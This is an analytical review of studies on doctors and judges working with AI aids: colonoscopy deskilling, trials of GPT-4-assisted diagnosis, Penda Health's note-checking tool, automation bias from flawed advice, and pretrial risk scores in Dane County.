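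Detection in the examinations with AI was also below the old rate, at 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it. A change in the patients or the working conditions would also explain why detection was lower both with and without AI. However, the drop to 25.3% is weak evidence, since it was not statistically significant after adjustment.

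A study of US veterans' hospitals gives some evidence that AI's benefit does not come only from comparison groups weakened by dependence on it. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, supplied detection software to randomly selected facilities. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies, and adenoma detection rose by 4 points at facilities that adopted the software while falling slightly at those that did not use it. Doctors at the facilities that did not use it had no such software to become dependent on.

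### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between the first and last phases disappeared after adjustment.

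Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill. For the experienced group, however, the confidence interval allows a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The designs also differ, because the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the software is gone. That would reassure a hospital that gives up AI, but a doctor whose AI suddenly breaks down would, like the Polish doctors, be working without it soon after using it.

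A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. They compared 4,712 matched patients and found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single hospital and that developers of the software were on the research team. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some deskilling.

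The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) uses the same data to suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found significantly more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. But invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small adenomas, so the gap could also mean that sicker patients were examined without AI despite the matching. Either way, a steady detection rate does not prove that doctors are still finding the growths that matter most.

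One study supports deskilling and two count against it, but all three are open to serious objections, so the Polish result is best treated as a warning that needs testing. Sánchez classes it as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. Budzyń and colleagues later described their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

### Weighing the gain against the loss

Suppose the fall is real and AI caused all of it. Whether patients as a group still benefit then depends on how many examinations doctors do without AI. Let g be the gain in detection with AI, l the loss without it, and s the share of examinations without it. The overall change in the detection rate is

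(1 − s)g − sl.

Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI added 8.1 points, and their own study gives a loss of 6.0. If doctors do 200 of every 1,000 examinations without AI, they find adenomas in about 65 more patients with it and 12 fewer without it, a net gain of 53. The two effects cancel when

s = g/(g + l) = 8.1/(8.1 + 6.0) = 0.57.

AI would therefore raise overall detection if doctors worked without it in fewer than 57% of examinations. This threshold ranges from 44% to 84% across the confidence interval for the loss.

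The calculation assumes that AI adds 8.1 points to doctors' detection rate before they ever used it. If the comparison groups in the trials had already lost six points through deskilling, the true gain over the old rate would be only 2.1 points, and the threshold would fall to 2.1/8.1, or 26%. In Poland, doctors did 47% of the later examinations without AI, so the first calculation predicts a small overall gain, but the combined detection rate in that period was 24.0%, more than four points below the old rate. Detection was below the old rate even with AI, so no mix of examinations with and without AI would have restored it.

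A hospital with AI in every room would rarely work without it, so even a six-point drop in doctors' unaided detection rate would barely change the hospital's average. The drop would affect only the few patients examined while the software was down, or by a doctor who had moved to a clinic without it. The calculation also counts every patient with a detected adenoma equally, which is questionable if the extra adenomas found with AI are mostly very small.

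### Overriding the software with a weaker skill

Deskilling could also do harm while the software is running. A doctor can correct the software by dismissing a false mark or by finding a growth it missed. Finding a missed growth depends on the same skill at searching unaided that seems to have declined in Poland.

Suppose the software marks 90 of every 100 adenomas in view and a doctor finds five of the other ten, for a total of 95. If her searching gets worse and she finds only three of the ten, the total drops to 93. That still looks excellent, although she now catches 30% of the adenomas the software misses instead of 50%. A hospital that checked only her results with AI could overlook the change. Doctors may also hesitate to use the skill they still have. Allan Tucker, an AI professor quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that someone who overrules the software and is wrong has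 to defend that choice, so agreeing can feel safer.

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology had improved so much that they could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is a good argument for letting a skill go once something else can replace it. The argument is weaker for colonoscopy at present, because only the doctor's own searching will catch a growth that the software leaves unmarked.

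In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) also think that doctors can safely shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining, provided hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring each doctor's performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. Separate measurements would also help show whether a hospital meets a legal requirement for competent overseers, since years of experience alone may not guarantee competence.

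If AI really raises the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points, every 100 practice examinations on real patients without it would leave about eight patients with adenomas that the doctor would have found with it. Simulated examinations, which van de Sande and colleagues also suggest, would avoid this harm, but neither the Polish study nor the later ones tested whether either kind of practice maintains the skill.

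## Doctors advised by language models

The software used in breast screening and colonoscopy marks a place on an image, and the doctor can check the mark by looking there. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT can take a patient's history and return a list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and a plan of tests and treatment. The list may include a disease the doctor had not considered. But the doctor has to judge an argument instead of checking a single spot, and a wrong argument can read as fluently as a right one.

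Good explanations can make bad advice harder to spot. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care doctors did not show this pattern, but *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

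### The first trials with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a late-2023 study in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 along with their usual resources, and half had only the usual resources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group the doctor was in.

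The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers ran GPT-4 on the cases without the doctors, it scored 92%. Doctors who had the model would have done much better if they had copied the answers the researchers got from it.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the questions may explain part of this gap, because they had refined their own instructions to the model in advance. Of the 50 doctors, 29 had never used ChatGPT or had used it less than once a month. The scoring may also have favoured the model, since it gave credit for each relevant finding and a model can list these quickly. The cases were tidy summaries written by clinicians, so the trial did not test whether a model can interview a patient or work out which facts matter. Goh and colleagues therefore warn against using the result to justify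 diagnosis without a doctor.

A second trial by the same group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 doctors on what to do next for the patients in five cases. These questions are largely normative, and graders scored the answers against a standard that experts had agreed on in advance. Doctors with GPT-4 scored more than six percentage points higher than those without it. According to *AI Consilium*, the doctors with GPT-4 also took longer than those without it, and they did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone.

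### Trials with more structured advice

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on these results by changing how doctors and the model worked together. They customised GPT-4 to compare its own assessment with the doctor's, point out where the two disagreed and criticise both assessments. Of 70 US doctors, 27 could see the model's answer before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then pasted their answers into the model and could revise them.

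Doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 85%. Those who consulted it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they consulted it. The model alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract, and neither figure differed significantly from the scores of the doctors who used it. The doctors came much closer to the model than in the first trial, but there was still no sign of complementarity.

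The second opinion was also less independent than the researchers intended. They had told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. A model used this way may repeat the doctor's mistake. Pooling diagnoses made separately by the doctor and the model would avoid this problem.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested advice given during a live conversation. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, a tool using OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. The comparison favours the tool because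 doctors without it could not look anything up. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the tool.

Cusacovich and colleagues also looked at consultations in which the tool's leading suggestions were wrong. Doctors' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 55.8% of these cases when they could see the suggestions, and in 38.8% when the tool ran hidden in the background. The difference is consistent with over-reliance but was not statistically significant.

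A review cited in *AI Consilium* found that clinicians using language models did better on average than those without them on several measures of diagnosis, but that the effect varies and many of the studies may be biased. Sánchez concludes that AI has not improved doctors' open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but his review excluded preprints and bases this conclusion only on the trial by Goh and colleagues. The trials of GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also weak evidence of how much today's stronger models would help.

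### Checking clinicians' notes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check these clinicians' notes during real visits.

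In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In the second version, the software automatically sends the notes to the model whenever the clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. If the model finds no problem, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. A serious concern produces a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, although they can keep their original decision. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

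In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at 15 clinics access to the second version. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
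|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. The implied rates of treatment errors were about 57% and 49%.

The standard is rather uncertain, though, because two physicians rating the same visit reached only fair agreement on whether it contained an error. The raters also judged care from the written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may have been better record-keeping. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

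The benefit also depended on persuading clinicians to act on the alerts. At first, they left serious concerns unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of their visits with unresolved concerns fell to 20%, while their colleagues' share stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, to the 12.7% in the table. Extra attention from managers may explain some of the later improvement.

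Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first check produced a red rating also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning, which would be the opposite of deskilling. But clinicians may also have learned to write notes in the way the model expected, and the study did not test how well they worked after losing access to the tool.

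### Whether patients did better

Fewer errors in the notes may not mean that patients recover better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested the effect on patients more directly. It studied 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis.

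Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the patients in the other group.

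The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients, but it could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

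An expert panel did find better care in the records of clinicians who had the tool. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high, as were their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases. Since most of the advice was good, the main problem was probably that clinicians relied on it too little.

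A Nairobi clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home an infant whose heart defect a specialist later confirmed. In the earlier Penda study, an infant died after the model produced several red alerts about breathing and oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts did not yet display reliably.

### Deliberately wrong advice

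The Penda studies provide little evidence about what happens when clinicians receive bad advice, because bad advice was uncommon. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested this directly. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

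Doctors with the unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice also reduced the accuracy of the doctors' top-choice diagnoses from 90.5% to 76.1%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

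These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the advice did no harm in the other three, the adjusted loss in the affected cases was about 28 points. Trained doctors were still misled by flawed advice, but every doctor in the trial had training, so we can't tell whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors with the flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. As in the Dratsch experiment on mammograms, the advice was wrong far more often than a useful system's would be.

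*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested a possible remedy. In it, 72 trained doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not separate the effects of the two kinds of information. The traffic light would also be less useful for errors that arise naturally if the other models tended to make the same mistakes.

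### Wrong labels and patients' recoveries

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors notice that a system is wrong once they see what happens to their patients. They ran two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. The AI appeared only as a simple label, without the explanations a language model can give.

Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI system had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The participant decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The drug actually worked equally well in both groups.

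In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Participants treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled less sensitive. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both, so they overestimated the drug mainly for the patients labelled highly sensitive.

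In the second experiment, with 118 participants, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Participants still gave it to 78% of the patients falsely labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups respectively, when the correct answer was zero.

Participants may have been reasonable to trust the labels at first, since they knew nothing else about the disease or the system and, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, doctors normally work within tested protocols. The evidence was also hard to interpret. In the first experiment, an average participant treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, few enough for chance to hide a moderate difference in recovery. Neither experiment included labels from a human source, so participants may have been deferring to labels in general rather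 than to AI in particular. Still, the second experiment suggests that seeing outcomes is not a reliable safeguard even when feedback is immediate, and feedback in a real clinic is usually slower and less complete.

### Alerts compared with first answers

AI Consult lets clinicians make a decision and interrupts them only when the model detects a likely serious error. Other systems show the model's answer before the doctor decides, so a wrong answer can lead her into a mistake she would not otherwise have made. If AI Consult fails to flag an error, the doctor is left with a mistake she had already made. A false alert can also cause a new mistake, but alerts appear in only some cases.

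Suppose a clinician would make errors in 300 of 1,000 visits. Alerts appear in 150 of those visits and in 70 of the other 700. If she corrects 100 errors and wrongly changes 10 good decisions, her errors fall to 210. A model that answered first might also help with the 150 errors that produced no alert, but it could mislead her in any of the 700 visits she would have got right.

The absence of an alert can mislead too, as it did for the students in the NASA simulator. At Penda, the physician panel found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of the visits where the model's final rating of the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of those where its rating of the treatment was green, so a clinician who took green to mean there were no errors would often have been wrong. The model can also check only what the clinician has written down, so it may miss errors that arise because the clinician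 didn't ask the patient a relevant question.

The trial by Everett and colleagues is the most direct test of whether the model should answer first or second. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This favours having the model answer first when it is usually right. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial provides little evidence about safety when the model is wrong. In the study that Columbia DBMI describes, doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first, which would increase the harm from bad answers as well as the benefit from good ones.

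Some evidence suggests that doctors do not simply copy a model in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors whose patients had used it from other doctors' notes. But similar notes do not show that doctors would catch a dangerous error.

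None of these trials shows that alerts are safer than first answers. The Penda studies compared care with alerts to care without AI, and the model's red alerts were mostly sound. The trials with planted errors used advice that was wrong in half the cases. The difference in results could come entirely from how often the advice was wrong. A fair test would use the same model for both alerts and first answers, leave its natural errors in place, and count the harm from ignored or missing alerts as well as from wrong answers.

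## Bail hearings in Dane County: judges given a risk score

Deciding bail is largely forecasting, which formulas have long done well, rather than applying legal rules to settled facts. But it is hard to tell whether a machine reduces judges' mistakes, because nobody learns whether a person kept in jail would have come back to court. Researchers from Harvard and other universities partly got around this problem by running a randomised trial of a risk score in real hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin.

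### The hearing and the score

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how these hearings work. About two days after an arrest, a person still in custody appears before a court commissioner, who acts as the judge. The commissioner sees 20 to 40 people in an afternoon and spends three to seven minutes on each. The commissioner has the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the incident. A prosecutor and a public defender can add details, such as the arrested person's criminal record or whether they have a job and family nearby.

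The commissioner mainly chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person go on a promise to return without paying anything in advance, and cash bail, which keeps him in jail unless he deposits a set sum. Some people pay, so cash bail is not quite the same as detention. Under Wisconsin law, the commissioner can set bail only at the amount needed to make the person return to court, but can impose other conditions to protect the public.

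The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula that estimates how someone will behave if released. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) lists its nine factors: age, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, court dates missed in the past two years, court dates missed before that, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. Race and sex are not among them. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that helps courts use the PSA, each factor earns points based on how strongly it predicts each outcome. The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes/no flag for the risk of a new violent offence.

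In Dane County, a second formula combined these scores with local policy and resources to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. The commissioner was free to ignore the recommendation. The system is much simpler than modern AI and closer to the formulas Meehl reviewed in 1954.

### Why a formula might do better

The best-known argument for using algorithms in bail hearings comes from a study of New York City, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated letting it decide whom to release. They estimated that it could reduce misconduct before trial by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without increasing misconduct.

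A judge may jail more people than the algorithm would because he predicts risk poorly or because he cares more about missed court dates. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a statistical test to separate mistaken predictions from such preferences. Applying it to New York judges, he estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting risk from defendants' characteristics. Courthouse News, which puts the number of decisions he analysed at 758,027, misreports this share of judges as a 20% gain in accuracy from using algorithms. Rambachan found that the effects of replacing judges with an algorithm are ambiguous and depend on the policymaker's goals.

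These studies compare judges with algorithms working alone. They do not show what happens when a judge receives a score and is free to reject it.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Suppose a judge gives signature bonds to 750 of 1,000 people, and the police rearrest 200 of them before trial. Those 200 are false negatives. The other 250 people get cash bail, and those who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond are false positives. Nobody can count the false positives because nobody saw what they would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. If we check only how often released people offend, a judge who releases only the safest people will look accurate, however many others he jails without need.

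In Dane County, court staff calculated the score for everyone but gave the commissioner the printout only if the case number was even. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how this reveals the change in false positives, even though their total remains unknown. Case numbers have nothing to do with the defendant, so about the same share of each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Call that unknown share q. Everyone in it received either a signature bond, which was a correct release, or cash bail, which was a false positive. If t is the share of correct releases and f the share of false positives, then in both groups

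t + f = q.

If seeing the score raises t by one percentage point, f must fall by one point, whatever q is.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives counts from an early version of the trial's data. The counts cover 1,891 people, each at their first hearing during the study period.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
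| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, then new criminal activity | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new criminal activity | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

When judges were given the score, false negatives were 1.1 percentage points lower and needless cash bail was 0.7 points lower. Together that is about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases, a difference that chance could easily explain. A simple calculation from the case counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about nine fewer mistakes per 100 cases to between five and six more.

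Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more careful method, and also found no significant change in false negatives, false positives or total mistakes. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the interval above suggests the trial could still have missed a benefit or harm large enough to matter to a court that hears thousands of cases.

### The commissioner against the score alone

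The commissioner did respond to the score. An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), reports that his decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when he could not see it and 24.5% when he could. In both groups, he disagreed mostly by choosing a signature bond when the formula recommended cash bail. Greiner and colleagues also found that bail types and amounts varied less in cases with the score. The score therefore seems to have reduced noise, as supporters of formulas would expect, but it did not make decisions detectably more accurate.

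Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the formula alone had determined bail. When the formula recommended cash bail but the commissioner chose a signature bond, the researchers could see how the person behaved and therefore whether cash bail would have been needless. When the commissioner imposed cash bail but the formula recommended a signature bond, they could not see how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so they calculated the best and worst possible results for the formula, which gives a range instead of a single estimate.

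Even with that uncertainty, the formula alone would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the commissioner did. The difference in false negatives was not significant. The researchers also gave Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, the information that the PSA uses and asked it to decide on bail. It too was harsher than the commissioner and did not clearly produce fewer false negatives. Llama 3 is far behind today's models, so we can infer little about them from its poor result. But a stronger model given the same few facts would still lack much of what the commissioner heard in court.

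The comparison also partly reflects how strict the formula and the commissioner were. In the cases without the score, the formula recommended cash bail for 36.5% of people and the commissioner imposed it on 25.2%. Whichever is stricter will usually produce more false positives, even if both rank people by risk equally well. Dane County could have rewritten its local formula to recommend cash bail less often, and the trial does not show how the commissioner would compare with that version.

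The researchers also looked for cases where showing the score would help. The best simple rule they found was to show it only for people who had the violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales. Compared with never showing the score, this rule would have prevented about one mistake per 100 cases.

### How bad is each kind of mistake?

Adding up false positives and false negatives treats them as equally bad, which many people would reject. Someone in jail awaiting trial may lose a job or a home, although no court has found him guilty. But someone released may hurt another person. Ben-Michael and colleagues make the choice explicit with the formula

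loss = false negatives + L × false positives,

where L is how bad one needless cash bail is compared with one signature bond followed by a new offence. If L is 2, needless cash bail is twice as bad. If L is 0.5, it is half as bad.

Here is an invented example for 1,000 cases in which the score is stricter than the judge.

| | False negatives | False positives | Loss if L = 0.25 | Loss if L = 1 | Loss if L = 2 |
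|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 220 | 180 | 265 | 400 | 580 |
| Score alone | 180 | 250 | 242.5 | 430 | 680 |

The score does better if L is 0.25, and the judge does better if L is 1 or 2. The two are equal when 220 + 180L = 180 + 250L, which gives L = 40/70, or about 0.57. Two people who agree on every number in the first two columns could still disagree about who should decide, because they may choose different values of L.

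For new criminal activity, the trial results favour the commissioner over the formula when L is between 1.78 and 100, and neither is clearly better when L is between 0.01 and 1.78. The paper's summary that the formula "yields worse classification performance" is a little too strong for this outcome, because the result is uncertain when L is 1, the value that treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues reports that the formula alone did make significantly more total mistakes about missed court dates and new violent offences.

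Choosing L requires a value judgment, and the local formula already contains one, because whoever wrote it had to decide how much risk justifies cash bail. A judge who follows the formula's recommendation accepts that judgment as well as the risk forecast. The commissioner told the researchers he suspected that the recommendations came out of a debate about community standards, for which there may have been too little time to prepare.

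Another problem is that the analysis treats cash bail as the right decision whenever the person would have offended on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have stopped him. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, the summary of the trial's final report, that only about 5% of people behaved differently because of the bail decision. If so, most false negatives would be offences that cash bail would not have prevented, which is a reason to worry less about them and more about needless cash bail.

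### One commissioner and one county

The final report covers all 30 months of the trial, whereas the 2025 paper uses about 40% of the cases. Danser and colleagues found that the score moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner could see the score and 58% when he could not. But 28% of all cases with the score and 27% of those without it involved new criminal activity, a difference that was not significant. Missed court dates, new violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

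Besides the weak effect of bail, the researchers suspect that the score did not sort people well by risk. People with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. A more accurate score might have helped more, but only as far as bail decisions could change what people did.

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the overwhelming majority of the hearings, which is the trial's greatest weakness as evidence about judges in general. If he was unusually good at judging risk, the score could do little to improve his decisions, and the formula alone would compare less well with him than with an average judge. He might also have used the score differently from other judges. He paid most attention to the score for missing court and little to the violence flag or the final recommendation, yet the 2025 paper evaluates the system by that recommendation.

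Hanson called the score "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. When a researcher asked what he would say if it had no effect on missed court dates, new offences or jail time, he replied, "I'd be astonished." A decision-maker's confidence in a tool is apparently not good evidence that it works.

He also thought he had become better at guessing the score when he could not see it. If so, the score also influenced his decisions in cases where it was withheld, and the trial would understate its effect. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain why trials that randomise case by case are vulnerable to this. People may come to trust a tool more with practice, learn from it, or grow tired of it, and each can change how they decide without it. The same difficulty arose with the Polish colonoscopy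 doctors. Wang and Baiocchi recommend a trial in which some decision-makers always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later ones in Dane County and found no sign that they did, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

The method for counting false positives also assumes that the score affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision. But the commissioner usually mentioned the score in court with the defendant present. If hearing it changed how some defendants behaved afterwards, the assumption would be false, though there is no evidence that this happened often.

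Dane County expanded the score's use four years before the final report. According to the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019), the score would be available in hearings for all defendants in custody from January 2020. In WisPolitics' *Dane County* (2026), the county announces that it will spend a year reviewing its pretrial system with help from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research.

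### Do other judges' overrides help?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of many judges, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It examined bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and often overrode it. The study compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. For example, a judge who released 70% of defendants was compared with the algorithm releasing the 70% it rated safest. Unlike the Dane County comparison, this method separates a judge's skill at prediction from strictness.

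The researchers still faced the selective labels problem. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges dealt with similar defendants. The researchers used the behaviour of defendants whom lenient judges had released to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved if released.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions elsewhere, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, which is some evidence that a joint decision can be better than an algorithm alone.

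The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. The better judges had similar years of experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

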